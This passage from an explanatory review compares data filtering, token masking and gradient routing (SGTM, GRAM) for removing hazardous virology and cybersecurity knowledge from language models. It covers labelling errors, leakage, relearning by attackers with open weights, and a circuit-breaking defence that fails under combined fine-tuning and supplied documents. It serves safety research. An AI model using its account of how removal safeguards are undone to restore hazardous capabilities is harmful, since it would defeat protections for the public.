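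Ronchetti's method protects harmless knowledge first. It finds the directions in a model's internal activity that the model uses to answer harmless questions about a dual-use subject, then allows edits only outside them. One version kept at least 99.6% accuracy on matched harmless questions, but it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1% in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 38.4% to 31.5% in a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. A likely reason is that much of the hazardous knowledge lies along the protected directions. However, he also edited only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, which limits how much any edit could remove.

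## How do labelling errors change the comparison?

When a classifier misses hazardous text, the model learns from that text and removal gets weaker. Flagging harmless text increases the collateral loss, because the model loses something useful. Many of the experiments so far had nearly perfect labels. For example, Roland and colleagues knew which collection each paper in their data came from. A developer sorting the open web can't be that sure of the labels, and the methods respond differently to mistakes.

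| Method | Hazardous text the classifier misses | Harmless text the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Trains the whole model | Disappears, along with the rest of its document |
| Token masking | Trains the whole model | Stays readable, but the model doesn't learn to predict it |
| Gradient routing | Trains the whole model, including the parameters the developer will delete | Trains only the parameters the developer will delete |

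### The price of caution

Suppose a classifier gives a document a probability $p$ of being hazardous. Let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the harm from keeping a hazardous document and $c_{\text{flag}}$ the harm from losing a harmless one. Flagging the document is the better choice when

$$p\,c_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,c_{\text{flag}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c_{\text{flag}}}{c_{\text{flag}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

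If deleting a harmless document is as bad as missing a hazardous one, the best threshold is 0.5. If missing a hazardous document is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.01, and among documents that score just above it, the filter deletes about 99 harmless ones for each hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which corresponds to a ratio of about 94 if their classifier's scores were accurate probabilities. A recipe or a football report would normally score near zero, so the extra deletions probably fall mostly on subjects close to the hazardous ones.

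Lowering the threshold raises both the forget loss and the retain loss of a filtered model. A token filter should raise retain loss less than a document filter, because it removes words instead of whole documents. With routing, the developer can instead label only the clear cases and let the uncertain text train the whole network. This is safe only if most of the hazardous knowledge in the uncertain text ends up in the parameters that the developer deletes.

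Glarou and Jaggi also treat text differently depending on the classifier's confidence, filtering out 20% of it but applying gradient ascent only to the highest-scoring 5%. A harmless document in that 5% would do more damage than one that was only filtered out, because the model would miss its content and also learn to predict similar text badly. They didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

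### Token filters with bad labels

Rathi and Radford tested how sensitive token masking is to errors by flipping labels at random. Each flagged token became unflagged with probability $r$, and each unflagged token became flagged with the same probability. If the classifier originally agrees with the reference labels on a share $a$ of the tokens, the error rate after flipping is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

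Their best classifier has an accuracy of $a = 0.89$, so flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. If a filter flags 200 of every 1,000 tokens, these flips would unmask 10 of those 200 and mask 40 of the other 800. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases in the error rate made removal much weaker, but further errors made little difference once the labels were poor.

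Some of that steep decline may come from the vocabulary effect described earlier. After training on a few mislabelled examples, the model learns roughly how common a word like "catheter" is, and its forget loss drops even if it has learned nothing about catheters. So the recovery in usable medical knowledge could be smaller than the recovery in loss.

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets the threshold for high recall and trains a large enough model. Such a filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In their threshold sweep, stricter masking strengthened removal but raised loss on every other subject. However, they ran the sweep only on their best classifier, not a poor one. A large model can also learn from the medical passages that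 slip through. And the filter won't remove harmless text evenly, since a low threshold could leave plenty of history and very little cell biology.

A better classifier reduces both mistakes together. If it flags $F$ tokens and the text contains $M$ medical ones, then

$$\text{wrongly flagged} - \text{missed} = F - M.$$

With $F$ fixed, each additional medical token the classifier flags means it flags one fewer harmless token. Rathi and Radford set several of their classifiers to flag 20% of the tokens and trained a series of models on each resulting version of the text. Models trained with the more accurate classifiers came closer to combining high loss on medical text with low loss on other text.

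Good token labels may be hard to get for a truly hazardous subject, so the study also tested coarser ones. A language model labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at classifying individual tokens than those trained on token labels. Language models trained on data filtered with these classifiers were also slightly worse, and the gap grew with model size.

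In a harder test, the researchers used labels with systematic errors. They trained weak classifiers on top of a pair of 13-million-parameter models, used them to label new text, and then trained classifiers based on much larger models on those labels. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the weak token classifiers that had labelled its training text, but the larger document classifier was consistently less accurate than the weak document classifiers that had labelled its own. One possible reason is that a document provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so individual errors matter less to a token classifier. Token filtering therefore has an advantage in fields where experts can label only a little text. However, the researchers scored the classifiers on a test set, so the result doesn't show how much biology a language model would lose.

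### Absorption

Routing tolerates missed text because of absorption, the tendency of unlabelled hazardous text to update parameters that already specialise in it. A model with two weights shows why this can happen. Suppose its output is $f + r$, where $f$ is reserved and $r$ is shared, and the correct output for text about viruses is 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + r - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = f + r - 1.$$

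Labelled text updates only $f$. Once it has raised $f$ to 0.9, with $r$ still at 0, the remaining error is 0.1. Unlabelled text then raises both weights equally to close that gap, leaving $f$ at 0.95 and $r$ at 0.05. Ablating $f$ reduces the output to 0.05. A filtered model has no reserved weight, so the same unlabelled text raises $r$ to 1.

This works only if the reserved weight is active while the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert and uses one expert per layer at a time. In their experiment on children's stories about trees and forests, unlabelled forest stories went through the expert for ordinary stories, which had to learn about trees without the forest expert. Deleting the forest expert raised the forget loss only when every forest story was labelled. Gradient routing raised it more than filtering did whenever some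 labels were missing, and this advantage remained after further training on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to that further training.

Missing labels also reduced routing's collateral loss, because they left less text to route. Routing only the text most confidently labelled hazardous therefore removes less hazardous knowledge but preserves more general ability, just as raising a filter's threshold does.

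Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly, in a model trained with SGTM to keep Spanish in its reserved parameters. They gave the finished model English and Spanish stories without any masking and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

As absorption predicts, Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters and updated them much more strongly than English stories did. English stories mainly changed the shared parameters.

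The evidence for the shared parameters is weaker. Absorption should protect them from Spanish, but their updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, since a large update might adjust something general without storing any Spanish. They measured a finished model that had been trained with perfect labels, so the result doesn't show how absorption develops when labels are missing from the start.

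The developer can't easily get this benefit without also losing neighbouring knowledge, as happened in the Wikipedia experiment, because both effects come from leaving the reserved parameters active on unlabelled text.

### English stories, Spanish stories

Shilov and colleagues trained models of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English (466 million tokens) and their Spanish translations (718 million tokens), so that they could control the number of missed examples exactly. Spanish was the forget domain. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as retain domain and left the rest unlabelled. They then moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories, the "undiscovered" data, into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them. They trained the filtered models on all the English stories and only the undiscovered Spanish ones.

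Even a few missed stories quickly lowered the filtered model's forget loss. SGTM's forget loss declined much more slowly and stayed above the filtered model's at every tested error rate except zero. SGTM also did better than the original gradient routing method on both languages at every error rate.

On English, however, SGTM did worse than filtering. With 1% of the Spanish undiscovered, its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. The filtered model trained on about 470 million tokens in total, whereas SGTM trained on nearly 1.2 billion, most of them Spanish. Both training sets contained the same English stories, so the difference comes from how the models were trained on them and from the ablation.

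In the finished models, SGTM removes more Spanish and filtering keeps more English. To match SGTM's removal, the filter would have to find nearly all of the remaining Spanish. In this experiment it could do that without losing any English, because a perfect filter can tell the two languages apart. For virology, finding the last 1% would mean deleting a lot of ordinary biology, which could easily remove more benign knowledge than SGTM does. The experiment can't show at what point the filter's loss would exceed SGTM's.

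### How much missed text leaks through

Shilov and colleagues express what gets past routing as leakage. They train ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and find the amount that gives the same Spanish loss as an SGTM model after ablation. They then divide that amount by the amount of Spanish the SGTM model read without labels:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{undiscovered Spanish tokens}}.$$

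With 20% of the Spanish undiscovered, the SGTM model read about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000:

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

The remaining parameters therefore learned about as much from the 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.67% of them. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text went undiscovered. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

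A model with a leakage of 0.67% may have kept more than 0.67% of its Spanish, because a model learns fastest from the first examples it sees. At the average length in this data set, 965,000 tokens is a little under 3,000 stories. The true leakage may also be higher, because the measurement uses uncalibrated losses, which can overstate how much ablation removed.

Between 8 million and 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less at every level of undiscovered data. If the trend continues, a developer using routing could leave more uncertain text unlabelled as models grow, and so spare more neighbouring knowledge. Filtering, however, may become harder with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research that found the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter for a larger data set would have to be more accurate.

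The larger models also trained on proportionally more stories, and the largest saw about eight times as many labelled Spanish stories as the smallest. More labelled text could by itself produce stronger absorption. The reserved part stayed at 64 hidden units per layer, so its share of each layer fell from 12.5% to about 3%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing to fine-tune much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than a subject learned in pretraining.

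### Harmless stories in the wrong group

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues vary both kinds of labelling error together. They label a chosen share of the Spanish stories and a chosen share of the English ones as forget-domain text, always keeping 10% of the English correctly labelled. Filtering removes the wrongly flagged English stories, which shortens the training run, while SGTM still trains on them but updates only the reserved parameters.

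SGTM had a higher English loss than filtering across most combinations of error rates. The gap was largest when the classifier found most of the Spanish and flagged little English, and it shrank as the classifier got worse. This is probably because wrongly flagged English is of little use to either finished model, since filtering deletes it before training and ablation later removes most of what SGTM learned from it. The appendix reports only the difference between the methods, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that SGTM's English improved.

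On Spanish, SGTM removed more knowledge than filtering at nearly every setting where the classifier missed some of the Spanish text. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. With a classifier that poor, a developer gets much stronger removal from SGTM for a fairly small extra loss of benign knowledge. The extra loss is largest, and the benefit smallest, when the classifier is excellent.

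The wrongly flagged stories were a random sample of the English ones, so a model could learn nearly the same things from the stories that remained. A virology classifier would flag vaccine trials far more often than detective stories, and the remaining text couldn't replace them as easily. The appendix therefore probably understates how much neighbouring knowledge a model would lose under either method when text is wrongly flagged.

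### GRAM with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with models of 400 million parameters. They split each file of training text in half and ignored the labels in one half. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM used and updated the core and all four modules when training on it. The table gives compute ratios with every special subject removed.

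| Method | Labels | General text | Subjects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Half missing | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | Half missing | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | Complete | 0.92 | About 0.5, from a similar run |

The last figure is only a rough guide. It comes from the scaling experiment described earlier, in which a filtered model of the same size kept virology and scored 0.50 on the other three subjects.

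Half the specialist papers were enough to restore most of the filtered model's performance on the subjects it was supposed to lose. GRAM removed far more of this knowledge but scored slightly lower on general text. The researchers suggest absorption as the reason but haven't tested it directly.

The complete filter's score of 0.92 suggests that thorough removal lowers performance on general text even when no text is wrongly flagged. The specialist papers made up about 1% of the training data, yet the model trained without them did only as well on general text as an unfiltered model stopped at 92% of its training. Roland and colleagues think knowledge transfers from the specialist papers to general text, which includes other scientific papers and code. If so, the half-labelled filter scored higher on general text partly because it failed to remove the special subjects. The size of the loss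 is uncertain, since filtered models scored from 0.91 to 0.99 on general text across the seven sizes in the scaling experiment.

These three results can also be roughly compared at the same removal score. A straight line between the two filters gives a general score of about 0.94 at a removal score of 0.60, slightly below GRAM's 0.96. That would mean GRAM lost less general knowledge for the same removal, but the estimate depends on the borrowed figure and assumes that scores between the two filters follow a straight line.

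Roland and colleagues also had to change GRAM's design to get this result, shrinking each module from about 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%. Unlabelled general text passed through every module, so larger modules could probably have absorbed more general knowledge, which ablation would then delete.

### Random gaps and systematic gaps

Random gaps in the labels are a favourable case for routing. If a random half of the virology papers are labelled, the reserved parameters are trained on examples from every part of virology and can develop features for all of it. But real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as text about a recent technique with its own vocabulary or a laboratory protocol that never mentions a virus by name.

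In the two-weight model, a topic with no labelled text starts with $f$ at 0. Unlabelled text then raises both weights equally, so $r$ ends at 0.5 instead of 0.05. A real network would probably keep even more of the topic, because the shared parameters greatly outnumber the reserved ones.

Filtering also does unusually badly when the gaps in the labels are random. Half of the papers on every topic stay in the training data, which is enough to teach the model much of each topic. If a filter instead found every paper on half of the topics and none on the others, its compute ratio might be about 0.5 on the first half and 1.0 on the second. The average of 0.75 would look better than the 0.85 in the GRAM experiment, although the model would still know the missed topics well. Routing's lead over filtering in average removal could therefore be smaller with realistic errors.

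The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this situation, because biology passages inside medicine and chemistry articles had no biology label. SGTM's lead over the weak filter nearly disappeared in that experiment's relearning test.

Absorption can still work when the labels have systematic gaps. In the virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues, it extended from the 20 routed words to the rest of the text in hazardous papers. The unrouted words appeared in the same sentences as the routed ones and presumably relied on many of the same features. A laboratory protocol with no virology terms shares fewer of those features, so routing it would require broader labels. Those labels would also send ordinary laboratory biology into the parameters marked for deletion.

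## Can harmless users get the lost knowledge back?

Collateral loss matters less if the people who need the lost knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs virology, can use a version of the model that retains it. For models that stay on the developer's servers, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the general public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. Shilov and colleagues give medical research and biosecurity defence as examples of legitimate uses for the fuller version.

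A developer could restore the knowledge by leaving a routed module switched on, adding a small adapter to a filtered model, training a filtered model on the removed text, or putting documents in the prompt. These methods differ in how much knowledge they restore and the resources they require.

### Why filtering needs a run for every combination

Roland and colleagues call the set of subjects that one version of a model keeps its capability profile. Document filtering fixes the profile before training starts, because whatever a model reads can change almost any of its parameters. A developer who wants one version with virology and another with cybersecurity has to train both from scratch. If one training run costs $C$ and there are $k$ restricted subjects, each of which can be kept or removed, the cost of offering every profile is

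$$C_{\text{filtering}} = 2^k C, \qquad C_{\text{GRAM}} \approx C.$$

Four subjects give sixteen possible profiles, and Roland and colleagues compared five of them. Filtering needed a separate run for each profile, while GRAM needed one run for all five, which accounts for their fivefold saving.

The saving depends on how many versions the developer would offer. Rathi and Radford propose only two, so GRAM would halve the training cost. A developer who would otherwise train a single filtered model would save nothing, although vetted users would gain a version they wouldn't have had.

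The table gives the cost of each route in units of one ordinary training run.

| Route | Five profiles | All sixteen profiles | What the developer stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 5 | 16 | A full model for each profile |
| GRAM | 1 | 1 | One model with four modules |
| Filtered model with adapters | 1 | 1, if the adapters work together | One model and four adapters |
| Filtered model, retrained in full | 1 | About 1.35 (an estimate explained below) | A full model for each profile |
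| Documents in the prompt | 1 | 1 | One model and the documents |

Storage matters too, because a full model kept for a few vetted laboratories would sit idle much of the time. Five filtered models of 800 million parameters each total 4 billion parameters, while GRAM's four modules together add about 200 million to a single model of that size.

### Leaving the module switched on

With its virology module on, the GRAM model predicted virology papers about as well as an unfiltered model. Roland and colleagues found that this performance held with all four modules on, even though they had never trained the model with more than one active. They point out that a single training run therefore gives sixteen configurations. Their published results cover six of these (no modules, each module alone, and all four) and leave out the ten with two or three modules. Turning on all four modules increases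 the model's active parameters by about a quarter, so running it takes more computation.

A module can be partly switched on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised the weight on one module's output from zero to one, the model's performance on that module's subject recovered to the unfiltered model's level, and its general performance stayed the same. A developer could give a medical school access to the virology module at a reduced weight. But lowering the weight probably weakens harmless and hazardous virology knowledge together, because training didn't separate the two within the module.

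Nor does switching on a module undo a general slowdown in the core, which vetted users share with everyone else.

SGTM offers only two versions of a model, one before ablation and one after. Shilov and colleagues wanted the model to have strong biology knowledge before ablation and little after it, but their early results show a tension between these aims. The table converts the compute penalties reported earlier into the size of an unfiltered model with the same biology loss. The full model has 254 million parameters.

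| Version of SGTM | Before ablation, for vetted users | After ablation, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Strict masking | 98 million | About 25 million |
| Loose masking | 212 million | 88 million |
| Weak filter, for comparison | No fuller version | 57 million |

Strict masking would therefore do little for a vetted biologist, while loose masking would leave more biology in the public version than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues didn't try to optimise both versions, and better settings may exist. GRAM came closer to achieving both aims, partly because it trained on the specialist text several times.

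### Adding adapters to a filtered model

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds knowledge to a finished model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix $W$, the developer trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If a user is entitled to a set $S$ of subjects, the model adds up their adapters:

$$W_S = W + \sum_{i \in S} B_i A_i.$$

Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each restricted subject, mixing in some general text. Each adapter had as many parameters as a GRAM module. In the 800-million-parameter models, a single adapter restored knowledge of its subject about as well as a GRAM module did, and general performance was also similar.

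Using all four adapters together made performance worse in every category than using the virology adapter alone. The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. One possibility is that each adapter learned some of the same general corrections, such as raising the probability of academic vocabulary, so using all four applied those corrections four times. GRAM's modules also trained separately on their own subjects, but GRAM's core had learned to work with any one of them switched on, which may have made it less sensitive to extra input.

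A hospital that needs only virology wouldn't be affected, but a government laboratory that needs virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity might be. The developer would probably have to train a separate adapter for that combination.

The add-on's design seems to matter less than when it is trained. In 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules from LoRA matrices, and in another test they replaced the adapters with small MLPs. Neither change made much difference to what the models kept or lost. Training the add-ons during pretraining instead of afterwards made a larger difference.

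Adapters also did worse in the experiment with children's stories, where the special topics made up more of the text. The table shows compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Full retraining of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

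The low general scores in the last two rows come largely from the fixed compute budget, since training of the general model had to stop early to leave compute for the later training. When the researchers shifted the balance towards general text, the general score with adapters rose from 0.82 to 0.90, while the score on the retained topics fell from 1.06 to 0.90. Roland and colleagues warn that their larger experiment favoured LoRA because it used little specialist text and made only one pass over it. A developer restoring a large subject might find that small adapters can't hold enough of it.

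A developer can train an adapter after discovering that some group needs a subject, whereas GRAM's modules have to be in place before pretraining. But the public version, which has no adapters, is only as safe as the filter applied to its training data. With half the labels missing, it scored as high on the removed subjects as an ordinary filtered model, and much higher than GRAM.

### Training the removed text back in

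Rathi and Radford argue that a developer could produce the fuller model without starting over, by training the filtered model on the text it had missed. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. They cite the experiment in which masking became about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. That result shows that a model keeps much of what it learns from medical text early in training, but not how well it learns medicine when the medical text comes only at the end, so the claim that retraining would be efficient is an inference.

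The full-retraining row in the table above reports a more direct test. Roland and colleagues trained a general model, made one copy for each restricted subject, and continued training all of each copy's parameters on a mixture of general and specialist text. This restored the story topics completely, and in the 800-million-parameter models it gave results similar to filtering.

The extra training was small. In the larger experiment, each copy trained on about 40 million specialist tokens and four times as much general text, for a total of 200 million tokens, or a little over 1% of the whole run. Each of the four subjects appears in eight of the sixteen profiles, so preparing every profile this way would take at most about $32 \times 200$ million tokens, or 40% of a run. Adding the general model gives the total of 1.35 in the cost table. The estimate assumes that a copy learning three subjects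 needs three times as much text as a copy learning one.

Relearning tests also give a rough estimate of how much training it takes to recover lost knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' weak-filter model caught up on biology after about 3% as many training steps as its original run. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models could recover with a smaller share of their pretraining compute.

The relearning tests stop when the loss on running text has recovered, but facts can take longer to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtered models that predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model still did worse on medical questions. Shilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that models may absorb knowledge less well after pretraining than during it. A vaccine researcher would need a model that had regained both the facts and the style of virology papers, which may take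 more retraining than the relearning tests suggest.

An outsider with the weights can do the same retraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for several thousand. The WMDP paper reports that the benchmark's data and questions cost more than $200,000. The developer has an advantage because the filter has already gathered the removed text in one place. That collection would also be useful to an attacker, so the developer would have to guard it.

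A university group working with public weights lacks this advantage. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on biology papers related to biological threats. The researchers present this as protection against misuse, but a harmless group trying to restore the same knowledge would meet the same resistance.

### Supplying documents in the prompt

The easiest way for a user to get lost virology knowledge back is to paste in a paper, or let the model find one with a search tool, and ask questions about it. This doesn't require changing the model.

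O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use such material. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers on biological threats and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

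This shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a paragraph, but a vaccine researcher needs much more than that. The researcher may need the model to identify a conflict between two papers or suggest a known result that nobody has mentioned. Such work depends on background knowledge that no single abstract contains. The amount of text is also a problem. The virology module in the GRAM experiment was trained on about 40 million tokens, so even a million-token prompt would hold only a fortieth of that, and the model would have to process the prompt again for new conversations unless the developer saved the results.

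Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to use supplied documents much as filtered models do, but they didn't test this. Rathi and Radford's small token-filtered models had trouble telling medical topics apart, so token filtering might leave a model less able to read a specialist paper, though nobody has tested that either.

Filtered models can also use hazardous information from documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues countered this with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it detects the target subject. Filtered models with this defence were less able to answer correctly, even when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. It would presumably also hinder a student who pasted in a harmless virology paper.

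A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, argues that removal is still useful even when models can learn from their prompts, because the developer of a closed model can inspect what users supply and an attacker has to pay to process large amounts of text. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give safety classifiers more text to examine. Such inspection works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. It also makes harmless users who supply virology papers more likely to trigger a warning.

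### Who would get the fuller model?

Roland and colleagues make the most detailed case for restoring knowledge selectively. They call current tiered access a coarse trade-off because it applies to whole models and accounts, so a user gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. They would instead grant access subject by subject, so that a security company could have the cybersecurity module without the virology one. This follows the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each user gets only the permissions a task requires. Granting access this way also protects better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), because the model can't use a module that is switched off, whatever the prompt.

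For a large laboratory using a closed model, this is a good solution to the loss of harmless knowledge inside the forget domain. It works much less well for people a developer is unlikely to vet, such as a biology student, a doctor in a small practice trying to understand an unusual infection, or a two-person security team. They also have legitimate questions, and they probably far outnumber biosecurity laboratories. A developer could vet more people, but each additional approval makes it more likely that an attacker gets through. The virology module can't solve this problem because it gives every approved user the hazardous knowledge along with the harmless.

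Knowledge lost from neighbouring subjects is even harder to restore this way. A cancer researcher whose model has become slightly worse at describing gene expression has no obvious reason to apply for access to virology knowledge, and may not notice that anything is missing.

Lost knowledge is harder to restore when a model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues count transparency, open research and decentralised access among the benefits of releasing weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dual-use modules first, so that the published models have "purely beneficial capabilities". But this also removes beneficial virology, and people who download the model have no developer to switch it back on. Sending the module separately to approved laboratories would be risky, because if one recipient leaked it, anyone with the public weights could put it back. At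 the 800-million-parameter size, the module would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. An adapter would have the same weakness.

Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may not want the added complexity of GRAM in a production system. Even if developers adopted it, most people would use the version with its modules off, so developers need to measure collateral loss on that version.
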